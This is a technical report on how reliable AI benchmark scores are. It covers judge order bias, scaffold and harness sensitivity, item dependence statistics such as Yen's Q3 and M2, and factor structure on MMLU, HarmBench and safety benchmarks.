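The coefficient had a ceiling near 1 because the systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, but small differences between systems were still undetectable. Var(sj) was 0.0011 on the win-rate scale, so with one judge the minimum detectable difference is at least 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or about 9 percentage points, however many items there are. Of 53 published improvements in win rate, 37 were smaller than the minimum detectable difference at the benchmarks' usual lengths.

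The order in which replies are presented also biases the results. A system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its reply came first, which is more than the median published improvement of 7.0 points. Evaluators need to run both orders rather than subtract a standard correction, because the advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them.

### Leading systems and prompt configurations

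The narrow spread among leading AI models lowers these coefficients, as it would any reliability coefficient. Among ten leading models, Anand found that differences between systems accounted for less than 3% of the variance on only two sets, the screened items (down from 16.6% across all systems) and MT-Bench (down from 4.5%). On Arena-Hard the share fell only from 19.2% to about 16%. Selecting items that separate a wide range of systems evidently did not produce items that separate the best ones. Adjacent systems in the true top ten were about 0.01 points apart on average, and one judge put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

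Comparing the 42 systems also overstates how well the items separate AI models, because differences between prompt configurations of the same model count as differences between systems. Configuration differences made up 56% of the system variance on MT-Bench. When the AI model is the object of measurement, the nine-judge ceiling drops from 0.60 to 0.40. This lower ceiling still doesn't count the choice of configuration as error. If each AI model ran with one configuration picked at random, the ceiling would be about 0.27.

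### Safety scores in different scaffolds

A scaffold is software around an AI model that may make it reason in steps, call several copies of it or split up its task. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six AI models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, with 60,112 scored answers in all. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user).

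Gringras treated AI models as the object of measurement and scaffolds and benchmarks as facets, and asked how dependable a single average safety score would be. The analysis covered five AI models because a sixth lacked valid results on sycophancy. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Averaging over eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the estimate only to 0.51.

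The AI models' true averages had an estimated variance of 0.00069, which is a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. A coefficient of 0.251 implies that the error has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points and that the minimum detectable difference is about 13 points. Among the five models, only the highest and lowest averages, 80.5% for Opus 4.6 and 66.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, were that far apart.

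The interaction between AI model and benchmark was the largest component, at 59% of the variance, meaning different models did well on different benchmarks. This variance counts as error for a claim about safety in general but not for a claim about these four benchmarks. Scaffolds had little effect on average but large effects in particular cases. A scaffold that splits the question into parts lowered Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy items by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

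The coefficient of 0.251 is very uncertain, because five AI models are too few to estimate the variance between models reliably. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 when a different method included the sixth AI model. Although the exact value means little, the analysis is good evidence against basing a decision on the average score.

### Items whose result depends on the setup

A harness is the code that presents items to an AI model and scores its answers. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 3,679 multiple-choice items to 12 open-weight AI models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations combined six orders of the options with four prompt formats. In the other two, the harness scored the option the AI model gave the highest probability instead of a written answer. The AI models always chose their most probable output, so random sampling cannot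 explain any change between runs.

Scores still depended heavily on the configuration, and Gemma4-31b's ranged from 31% to 89%. A typical alternative configuration reversed the order of about 29% of model pairs relative to a reference configuration. Gemma4-31b came first in 16 configurations and qwen3-14b in 8, depending mostly on whether the options were labelled with letters or digits. Two other models came first once each, by one item and by three, when the harness used probabilities. Of the three kinds of change, switching the scoring method turned the most correct answers into wrong ones.

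Parupudi calls an item fragile for an AI model if the model's result on it changes anywhere in the 26 configurations. Fragile items accounted for an average of 95.7% of the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. Five of the eleven neighbouring pairs had identical results on every item that was stable for both models.

The 95.7% is less damaging than it sounds, because stability is defined very strictly. An AI model with an independent 95% chance of getting an item right in each configuration would get it right in all 26 only about a quarter of the time. For two neighbours to differ on a stable item, one must be right in every configuration and the other wrong in every one. Only 2% to 9% of the items were stable for both members of a pair. A consistent lead can therefore come almost entirely from fragile items, so the reversals in rank are better evidence than the 95.7% that the setup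 matters.

The study also found that the 100 most discriminating items were fragile for 96% of the AI models on average, compared with 85% for all items. A short benchmark made from such items could have high reliability in the harness that produced the data and still rank the models differently in another harness. The evidence is modest, because Parupudi estimated discrimination from only 12 AI models and the correlation between discrimination and fragility was 0.28.

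### Which claim needs which error

The MT-Bench components show how the same scores support claims of different breadth. With 80 items, one judge and one judgment per reply, the variance of the observed scores is 0.081 in every row below. The claim determines how much of it is error:

| Claim | What counts as error | Coefficient | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on these items, with these replies and this judge | Repeated judgments | 0.98 | 0.10 |
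| Better on such items, with this judge | Repeated judgments and items | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Better on such items, with any judge like the nine | Repeated judgments, items and judges | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Better with any such judge and any of the three prompt configurations | Repeated judgments, items, judges and prompts | 0.24 | 0.69 |

The bottom row compares AI models, each with one configuration picked at random, and the others compare systems.

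On a benchmark with an answer key, a claim that model A is better than model B on these particular items only has to account for the variance between runs. If neither model's answers ever change, scores of 820 out of 1,000 for A and 810 for B are enough to show that A is better on them. A claim that A is better on items of this kind also has to account for the variance from items, which the binomial formula, the 2PL model and the paired standard error all include.

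To claim that one model is "better under any reasonable setup", an evaluator needs results from several prompts, scaffolds and scoring methods. A response matrix from one setup isn't enough, however large it is. The evaluator also has to decide which setups are reasonable, and people may disagree. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to score chat models by the probabilities they assign to the answer options would drop two of Parupudi's 26 configurations. A company that will use an AI model with one fixed prompt can test that prompt alone, because the effect of other prompts doesn't add error to its decision.

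## Whether answers are independent once ability is fixed

Suppose a benchmark asks ten questions about one passage, and an AI model misreads the passage. It may get several of the ten wrong for the same reason. The binomial formula and the 2PL model both treat these as separate mistakes, because they assume local independence. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen’s Q3*, write the assumption as

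P(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ) × … × P(xₖ | θ)

where xᵢ is the answer to item i. Answers to different items still correlate across the whole model population, since strong AI models do better on all of them. Local independence means that they correlate for no other reason.

Reliability depends on this assumption through the error variance. At a fixed ability, the variance of the summed score x is

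Var(x | θ) = Σ Var(xᵢ | θ) + Σ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ | θ)

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items. Local independence makes every covariance in it zero. If the covariances are positive, the real error variance is larger than the formulas give, and the calculated reliability is too high.

PRMSE depends on answers being independent once ability is fixed, because calculating the EAP score involves multiplying the probabilities of the separate answers. If an item has discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0, an AI model gets it right 82% of the time at ability 1 and 50% of the time at ability 0, so one right answer favours ability 1 by about 1.6 to 1. If the same answer is counted five times, the odds become nearly 12 to 1. The posterior distribution is then too narrow, and a PRMSE computed from it is too high.

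### What copied items do to alpha

Copying items is the extreme case. Take a benchmark of 20 items with equal variances and an average correlation of 0.1. Alpha is

20 × 0.1 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 0.69

Now copy each item five times. Each of the 100 items has 4 perfect copies and 95 other partners with a correlation of 0.1, so the average correlation is (4 + 9.5) / 99 = 0.136, and alpha is

100 × 0.136 / (1 + 99 × 0.136) = 0.94

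Every AI model has the same accuracy as before, so the ranking and its errors are unchanged. By the misordering formula, about 19% of random pairs are in the wrong order, not the 8% implied by an alpha of 0.94. Alpha is even higher with the copies than it would be with 100 different items of the same quality, which would give 0.92. Counting five runs of one item as five items would be much the same mistake.

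Real items are rarely exact copies, but groups of linked items still reduce precision, by the same formula as families of related AI models. If each group has m items and the correlation between their answers at fixed ability is ρ, the error variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be under independence. Suppose the 500 items of the earlier benchmark are ten questions on each of 50 passages, with ρ = 0.2. The error variance is then 2.8 times as large, and the standard error at an accuracy of 70% rises from 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points. The benchmark is about as precise as one with 179 independent items.

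### How AI tasks create dependence

Benchmarks for AI models contain many kinds of linked items:

- DROP and RACE-H, two reading tests, ask several questions about each passage.
- MGSM contains the same school mathematics problems in several languages. An AI model that can't solve a problem in one language will often fail it in the others.
- SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, and nearly half come from one of them, Django. An AI model that knows Django's code unusually well has an advantage on all of those tasks.
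- The later steps of a long agent task often need the results of earlier ones. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of success if the previous step succeeded and no chance otherwise. At fixed ability, the results of steps 4 and 5 then have a correlation of 0.87.
- A rubric applies many criteria to one reply. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use an AI judge that gives a separate verdict on each criterion. One missing step in a reply can make it fail several criteria.
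- Some items share a template. Li and colleagues think that shared templates or overlapping topics probably explain the most strongly linked items in ARC and HellaSwag.
- A block of questions can leak into the training data of some AI models, as Land and Bikel suspected for one reward model. Those AI models then do better on the whole block.
- An answer parser, the code that extracts the final answer from a reply, may fail to read one AI model's usual format and mark many right answers wrong. Desai and colleagues found distortions from answer format on four benchmarks.

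A second ability that only some items require has the same effect on their correlations.

### Yen's Q3

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that under the Rasch model any two items should correlate positively, so an item that correlates negatively with others is probably faulty. Copied or leaked items pass this check because they correlate strongly and positively. To find them, an analyst has to remove the effect of ability and then check whether the items still correlate.

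Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic, from 1984, uses residuals to check whether answers are independent once ability is fixed. For each AI model and item, the residual is the answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the chance of success that the response model predicts at the AI model's estimated ability. If the predicted chance is 0.82, the residual is 0.18 for a right answer and −0.82 for a wrong one. Q3 is the correlation, across AI models, between the residuals on two items.

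Under local independence, Q3 should be close to zero but slightly negative on average. Ability is estimated from the same answers, so an AI model's positive and negative residuals nearly cancel. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography* quotes Yen's approximation for this average, which is −1 / (k − 1) for k items.

This cancelling happens whether or not some items are dependent, so the average reveals very little. *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning* describes a 55-item questionnaire for women with breast cancer. Its average Q3 was −0.016, close to the −0.019 expected under independence. Yet the Q3 for two questions about numbness, one at rest and one during activity, was 0.70 above that average.

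Researchers usually look for pairs of items with a high Q3, but they disagree about what counts as high. Christensen and colleagues found published thresholds ranging from 0.1 to 0.7. They simulated 10,000 data sets in each of 204 settings, with 10 to 20 items and 200 to 1,000 people, making answers independent once ability was fixed, and recorded the largest Q3 in each data set. No single threshold suited every setting, but a Q3 more than 0.2 above the average generally indicated dependence. They recommend setting a threshold for each new data set by simulating independent answers from the fitted response model.

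They tried this on a nine-item scale on which teachers rate children's hyperactivity. The largest Q3 was 0.34, for the items on blurting out answers and having difficulty waiting for a turn. The largest value exceeded 0.24 in only 1% of the simulated data sets, so this pair was almost certainly dependent. A threshold of 0.1 would have flagged five pairs, and a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged none.

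Yazdani and colleagues refine the method for rubrics. To test a pair of criteria, they estimate the quality of each reply from all the other criteria, which removes the built-in negative bias. But errors in that estimate raise the correlation, especially with only 48 replies per prompt. They therefore run the same procedure on simulated verdicts that satisfy local independence and compare the results.

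### The M2 statistic

M2 tests how well the whole response model fits. It compares how often AI models got each item right, and how often they got both items in each pair right, with the frequencies the response model predicts. Comparing complete sets of answers would not work on a long test, because nearly all the possible sets never occur in the data.

Analysts usually convert M2 into the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA):

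RMSEA = √((M2 − df) / (df × N))

Here N is the number of AI models, and df is the number of frequencies compared minus the number of parameters estimated. Li and colleagues follow the convention that an RMSEA below 0.05 is good, 0.05 to 0.08 is acceptable and above 0.10 is poor. Dividing by df makes the RMSEA an average over all pairs, so a few dozen strongly dependent pairs among thousands barely change it. A high RMSEA can have causes other than dependence, such as curves of the wrong shape.

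### The evidence from ATLAS

The largest published check on AI benchmarks comes from ATLAS, the adaptive test of Li and colleagues. They fitted a 3PL model to each of five benchmarks, using the answers of more than 3,000 AI models, and reported both statistics. The table gives the share of pairs whose Q3 was more than 0.20 or 0.30 above the average:

| Benchmark | AI models | Items | Mean Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 | RMSEA |
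|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3,467 | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.048 |
| GSM8K | 3,775 | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.044 |
| TruthfulQA | 4,635 | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.069 |
| ARC | 3,747 | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.060 |
| WinoGrande | 4,680 | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.057 |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and that only a small subset of pairs is dependent. This is encouraging, but it supports the coefficients less than it seems to, because a mean residual correlation near zero is almost automatic and 1% of pairs is a lot on a long benchmark. Each HellaSwag item can be paired with 5,599 others, so 1% of pairs is an average of 56 per item. If those pairs had a residual correlation of 0.20 and all the others had none, the error variance of accuracy would be 1 + 56 × 0.20, or about 12 times its value under independence.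 At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error would rise from 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points, which is the precision that fewer than 500 independent items would give.

Chance may explain some of the high Q3 values, because many of the 3,467 AI models are related. If they were all unrelated, a Q3 of 0.20 would almost never arise by chance. But if the whole set carried only as much information as about 130 unrelated models, chance alone would put roughly 1% of question pairs above 0.20. It would put only 0.03% above 0.30, and the actual figure is 0.2%, so some of the dependence is probably real. A simulation that kept the families of models intact would give a better threshold.

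The RMSEA values have a different weakness. To keep the computation manageable, Li and colleagues calibrated the items in separate subsets and averaged the fit over them, so dependence between items in different subsets cannot affect M2. HellaSwag had 50 subsets of about 112 items, and only 2% of its item pairs were in the same subset.

Filtering also removed some of the items most likely to fail the checks before they were run. Li and colleagues dropped items that more than 95% of AI models got right, those whose results hardly varied, and those with a correlation below 0.1 with the total score. If success on an item depends mostly on a formatting trick or leaked data, the item may well correlate weakly with the total and be dropped. The results therefore describe only the items that remained, whereas leaderboards usually calculate accuracy over all items.

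Independence is also more likely to hold on these five benchmarks because none of them is built around sets of questions on one passage, tasks from one repository or the steps of one agent run. Four are older multiple-choice tests, and GSM8K asks for written answers to separate mathematics problems. The ATLAS results make approximate independence plausible for short, separate questions, but they provide no evidence about agent benchmarks, where dependence is likely to be much stronger.

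### A trait that only some AI models have

Items can be dependent even if they have no content in common. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues consider an unmodelled trait z that varies among AI models, such as how well they follow a required answer format. With a single ability, their equation for the tendency to get item i right is, apart from a constant,

yᵢ = λᵢθ + bᵢz + eᵢ

where λᵢ and bᵢ are the effects of ability and of the trait on item i, and eᵢ is independent error. If the response model leaves out z, the answers to items i and j have a leftover covariance of bᵢ × bⱼ × Var(z). It is zero unless the trait affects both items. So if some AI models exploit a format that others don't, the items in that format will look dependent, even if one is about chemistry and the other about law.

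Such a trait can lower reliability considerably without producing a single high Q3. Suppose that a formatting trick helps on 100 of 500 items, and half of the AI models at each ability level use it. On those items, the models that use it are right 80% of the time and the others 60%. On the remaining items, all models are right 70% of the time. The residual correlation between two affected items is 0.10² / 0.21 = 0.05, far below the usual threshold. But so many pairs are affected that the error variance of accuracy nearly doubles, and the standard error rises from 2.0 points to 2.9. For the leading group of AI models, whose true accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points, reliability drops from 0.68 to 0.52. Alpha rises from 0.68 to 0.76, because it treats differences in use of the trick as differences in ability.

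An evaluator who suspects a particular group of items can average each AI model's residuals over the group. In this example, the averages would differ by 20 points between the two kinds of AI model, and each model's average would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the pattern would be obvious.

Hardy and colleagues also looked for leftover dependence in their Open LLM Leaderboard data, which cover six newer benchmarks. They drew small samples of items from each benchmark 400 times and fitted six response models, ranging from a single ability to a general ability plus correlated abilities for each benchmark. They then estimated how much the fit would improve if particular pairs of items were allowed to have correlated errors. Some dependence remained under all six response models.

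This is good evidence that some benchmark items are linked in ways that ability doesn't explain, but it doesn't identify the cause. Hardy and colleagues note that the test shows only that the correlation isn't zero, and they don't trace the dependence to any particular format. The strength of the evidence is also uncertain, since they warn that related AI models make estimates look too precise but correct for this only elsewhere in the study.

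The findings are compatible with those from ATLAS, because many items can be weakly linked even when few pairs exceed 0.20. The studies also differ in that Hardy and colleagues analysed items from several benchmarks together, while Li and colleagues analysed each benchmark separately. Hardy and colleagues caution against fixed RMSEA thresholds, which come from simulations with 200 to 500 test-takers and fewer than 30 items.

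### Scoring whole tasks

The simplest remedy is to combine dependent items into one score. In the benchmark with 50 passages, each AI model would get a score from 0 to 10 on each passage, and alpha would use those 50 scores instead of the 500 separate answers:

| Coefficient | Weak to strong AI models | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha from 500 answers | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Alpha from 50 passage scores | 0.95 | 0.43 |
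| Actual reliability | 0.95 | 0.43 |

For the leading AI models, about 27% of random pairs would be ranked in the wrong order, rather than the 15% expected from an alpha of 0.80. The total scores are the same in both cases, so combining the answers loses no real precision.

Deleting dependent items can reduce a test's precision. On the hyperactivity scale, Christensen and colleagues found that combining the dependent items gave a better fit and more test information than dropping some of them.

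An evaluator can score an agent task as a single pass or fail, or by the number of steps completed. A single pass or fail score avoids dependence between steps but treats an agent that fails at the last step like one that fails at the first. Counting steps distinguishes the two agents, but the proof that a higher summed score indicates higher ability doesn't cover partial credit. Neither method removes dependence between tasks, for example when several come from one repository.

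### Testlet models

A testlet is a group of items that share something, such as a passage. A testlet model keeps the separate answers but gives each AI model an extra term for each group. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, used one for 17 AI models that graded pupils' answers to science questions. Each pupil's answer was an item, and all the answers to one question formed a testlet:

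P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b + u)))

The term u is how much better or worse the AI model grades answers to a particular question than its overall ability, θ, would predict. Once u is included, ten successes on one question may reflect a high u instead of a high θ, so they are weaker evidence of ability and the estimate of θ becomes less certain.

The drawback is the large number of extra parameters, one for each AI model on each question. Cong and colleagues used a fixed penalty to pull every u towards zero, which is equivalent to assuming in advance that u has a standard deviation of about 0.45. A PRMSE from such a response model would depend partly on that assumption, so it would be better to estimate the standard deviation from the data if there are enough AI models.

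Cong and colleagues also report that ability estimates from two halves of the data correlated at 0.99 or more. They split the pupils' answers within each question, so both halves covered the same questions. An AI model that happens to grade one question well therefore gets a higher ability estimate in both halves, which raises the correlation. Estimating how well the abilities would generalize to new questions would require putting all the answers to each question in the same half.

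### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors need no response model. Mandujano Reyes uses a formula from Evan Miller that adds the products of deviations within each group to the ordinary error variance:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1 / n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. In simulations with 250 groups, the clustered standard error was on average 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ordinary one, depending on the strength of the clustering and the size of the groups. Miller found ratios of up to 3 on real data from DROP, RACE-H and MGSM. With a ratio of 3, the average score is only as precise as it would be with a ninth as many independent questions.

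Those ratios exaggerate the problem for rankings because they include differences in difficulty between passages, which cancel in a paired comparison. An evaluator comparing two AI models should therefore apply the formula to the difference between their scores on each question. The remaining clustering comes from passages that suit one model better than the other.

A mixed-effects model is an alternative that estimates the variance between groups directly. But in a first version of the simulation, Mandujano Reyes found that it could estimate that variance as zero when right-or-wrong answers were weakly clustered, and so miss the clustering altogether.

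### When the groups are unknown

All these remedies require the evaluator to know which items belong together. This is easy when items share a passage or repository, but much harder when they were leaked or have a format that only some AI models exploit. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses an extension of the Rasch model that can help find such groups. It places AI models and items in a shared space, where the distance between an AI model and an item affects the chance of success. Items on which the same AI models do unexpectedly well should end up close together.

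With a map of AI models and items, an AI model with higher overall ability doesn't have to do better on every item, whereas in the 2PL it does. But each AI model and item needs its own coordinates, and a few dozen AI models provide little evidence about where thousands of items belong. An evaluator could use the map to find suspicious groups of items, read them, and check whether the ranking changes when each group counts as a single task.

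## Whether a benchmark measures one ability

Suppose a benchmark has 250 mathematics problems and 250 items on instruction following, such as a request to answer in exactly three sentences. Model A's true accuracy is 88% on mathematics and 72% on instruction following, while model B's is 76% and 82%. If both halves count equally, A leads 80% to 79%. If instruction following makes up 70% of the score, B leads 80.2% to 76.8%. Measurement error doesn't cause this reversal, since the accuracies are exact. The order depends on the weights, and high reliability doesn't show which weights are right.

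### Response models with several abilities

A multidimensional response model gives each AI model more than one ability. With two abilities, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

where a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations for the two abilities and d sets how easy the item is. A pure mathematics item has a discrimination of zero for instruction following. If both discriminations are 1 and d is 0, AI models with abilities of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have an 88% chance of success, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. That is unrealistic for a problem that counts as right only in the required format. An AI model that ignores the format fails it however good its mathematics is.

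An exploratory response model lets every item depend on every ability. The analyst can then rotate the axes without changing any of the probabilities, for example by replacing mathematics and instruction following with their sum and difference. The names of the abilities are therefore an interpretation. In a confirmatory response model, the analyst specifies in advance which items depend on which ability.

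### What each coefficient counts

When a benchmark measures several abilities, a model's true score is the score expected from its levels of all of them, so differences between models in any of them add to the variance of true scores. In the earlier example, using the formatting trick counted as error only because the aim was to measure a single ability.

In the mathematics and instruction benchmark, suppose the true accuracies on each half average 70%, have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate at 0.6 across the model population. If mathematics has weight w, the variance of true scores is

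Var(τ) = 0.0225 × (w² + (1 − w)² + 2 × 0.6 × w(1 − w))

By the binomial formula, the error variance of each half is at most 0.70 × 0.30 / 250 = 0.00084, and the error variance of the weighted score is at most 0.00084 × (w² + (1 − w)²). The last two columns of the table show how well a straight line predicts true accuracy on each half from the weighted score, measured as the share of variance explained.

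| Weight on mathematics | Model A | Model B | Reliability, at least | Mathematics explained, at least | Instruction following explained, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83.2% | 77.8% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 76.8% | 80.2% | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

Reliability barely changes with the weights. Alpha for the equally weighted score is also 0.98, so a high alpha is not evidence that a benchmark measures one ability. If the scores are normally distributed, the first and last rows order about 13% of random pairs of models differently even without measurement error, while measurement error puts only about 5% of pairs in the wrong order in either row. Adding items would reduce the measurement error but not the 13%.

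PRMSE depends on which ability the evaluator wants to predict, and on whether the prediction uses one summary score or all the answers. The equally weighted score explains only 78% of the variance in true mathematics accuracy, but the 250 mathematics items alone explain 96%. The answers therefore contain enough information to rank AI models on mathematics, but averaging the two halves of the benchmark loses some of it. If an evaluator fits a 2PL model with one ability to all 500 items, that ability is a blend of the abilities the two halves measure, with weights that depend on the items' discriminations. A PRMSE close to 1 then means only that the answers predict this blend well.

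### The general factor

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median is nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people's scores on mental tests in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, a single hidden variable that influences scores on every test.

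Several analyses of AI models support a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. The usual figure for human tests is 40% to 60%.

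Other studies have found more factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single general factor. It argues that such analyses need a very broad set of tests, which these studies lacked. A factor analysis can find only the abilities on which its benchmarks and AI models differ.

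For the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues preferred a bifactor model, in which the response to each item depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to the item's benchmark. A tenfold increase in an AI model's parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor but almost no change (−0.08) in the factor specific to IFEval, a test of instruction following. AI models with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, were 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and 0.22 lower on the general one. Size and tuning evidently affect different parts of the score, much as in the two-ability example.

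However, the more flexible structures still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, so a good fit doesn't prove that each benchmark measures a separate ability.

The choice of score mattered most at the top. The leaderboard's ranking and Hardy and colleagues' ranking by the general factor correlated at 0.86 overall, but only one AI model was in the top 1% of both. Some of this difference may have arisen because their estimates of the general factor also used each AI model's size, type of training and contributor, which can pull the estimate for an unusually good model towards what is typical for its kind.

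### Why pooling weak and strong AI models produces a general factor

Suppose that, among AI models of the same generation, scores on five benchmarks are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The first principal component within a generation then explains only 20% of the variance, the least possible with five benchmarks. If an equally large new generation averages 4 units higher on every benchmark, pooling the two generations raises each benchmark's variance from 1 to 5 and creates a covariance of 4 between every two benchmarks. The benchmarks now correlate at 4 / 5 = 0.8, and the first component explains (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 84% of the variance.

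Real benchmarks are correlated even within a generation. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend in release date from each benchmark, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. But release date accounts for only part of the range in strength, because companies release small and large models at the same time. Some of the 77% probably reflects differences in model size.

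Krakauer also used four benchmarks to analyse separate periods. The first component explained 92% of the variance for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next seven, and 64% for four released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length appeared. Krakauer reads the decline as growing specialization, but warns that the samples are too small to confirm it. Four models are far too few, because even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average in a sample of that size.

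Finding a general factor also doesn't show why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations. One underlying ability may govern performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, or developers may work separately on many abilities because customers want them all. Either would produce much the same correlations.

That analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023, and its first component explained about half of the variance. A second component, of borderline significance, was high for AI models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

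The pooled factor is good evidence that recent AI models are better than those of a few years ago at nearly everything on these benchmarks. It is weak evidence about how the leading models differ, because they are close in general ability and more of the variance among them comes from their particular strengths.

### MMLU: two abilities that are almost the same

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* audited the benchmark using 1,000 open-weight AI models and all 14,042 test items. Its confirmatory response model gave each AI model one ability for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for all other subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. A separate split-half estimate of this correlation, corrected for measurement error, was 0.977.

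Two abilities predicted held-out answers better than one, and the improvement, though tiny, was far too large to be chance. The total gain was 243.6 units of log-likelihood over 703,696 answers, which raises the probability that the response model assigns to a typical answer by about 0.03%. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, so about 8% of random pairs of AI models would be in a different order on one ability than on the other.

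The paper concludes that MMLU mainly rewards the retrieval of facts rather than reasoning. The split between STEM and other subjects is weak support for this because, as the paper acknowledges, College Biology is a STEM subject that requires a lot of recall, and Formal Logic is outside STEM. The effect on rankings is also uncertain. Of the 50 AI models with the best overall scores, 22% were not in the top 50 on STEM. But random sets of items the same size as the STEM section displaced 14% of the top 50 on average, and random groups of 19 whole subjects displaced 22%. The paper doesn't treat the displacement as independent evidence for two abilities.

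For this population, MMLU comes close to measuring one ability. But the AI models ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters, and the correlation between the two abilities could be much lower among similar models. Suppose the standard deviation of general ability were a fifth as large in a leading group, the same ratio as between the two groups in the earlier 500-item example, while the specific differences stayed the same size. The shared variance would drop from 0.965 to 0.965 / 25 = 0.039, the specific variance would stay at 0.035, and the correlation would be 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.035) = 0.52. About a third of random pairs of models would then be in a different order on the two abilities. The audit found that some strong AI models had unusual profiles. For example, Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its ability in other subjects.

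### HarmBench: refusal and copyright

HarmBench produced a much clearer separation. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used results for 81 AI models on 398 items from HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks. Of these items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place a harmful request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

They hid a fifth of the answers, fitted each response model to the rest and used log-loss to measure how well it predicted the hidden ones. Log-loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the response model gave to the actual answer.

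| Response model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, 2PL | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, 3PL | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, one per type of item | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one per kind of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The 2PL with one ability did far worse than the Rasch model, which is a special case of it, so the estimation probably went wrong. The 3PL is a fairer comparison, and the model with three abilities still beat it in all five random splits of the data. The improvement of 0.064 per answer is about 180 times as large as the one on MMLU. Rasch models with one and three abilities showed a similar gap, so unequal discriminations don't explain the improvement.

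Refusal of direct requests and refusal of requests in a scenario correlated at 0.785. Copyright items correlated with the two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model memorized it in training, whereas refusing a dangerous request depends on whether the model recognizes the harm. Without the copyright items, using two abilities instead of one reduced log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278.

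Scoring copyright separately can therefore remove most of the practical problem. The number of abilities remains uncertain, since assuming three predicts about as well as assuming seven. The results also depend on two AI judges and on a strict rule that an answer passed only if both gave it full marks.

### When a more reliable safety score measures something else

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for abilities shared by their eight safety benchmarks. They estimated a separate 2PL ability for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

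The evidence for three factors is weaker than the evidence against a single factor. Another test for the number of factors kept only two. In a response model fitted directly to the items, a common criterion that penalizes extra parameters also favoured two abilities, although predictions for AI models outside the fit kept improving up to four. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider "at least two" the robust conclusion.

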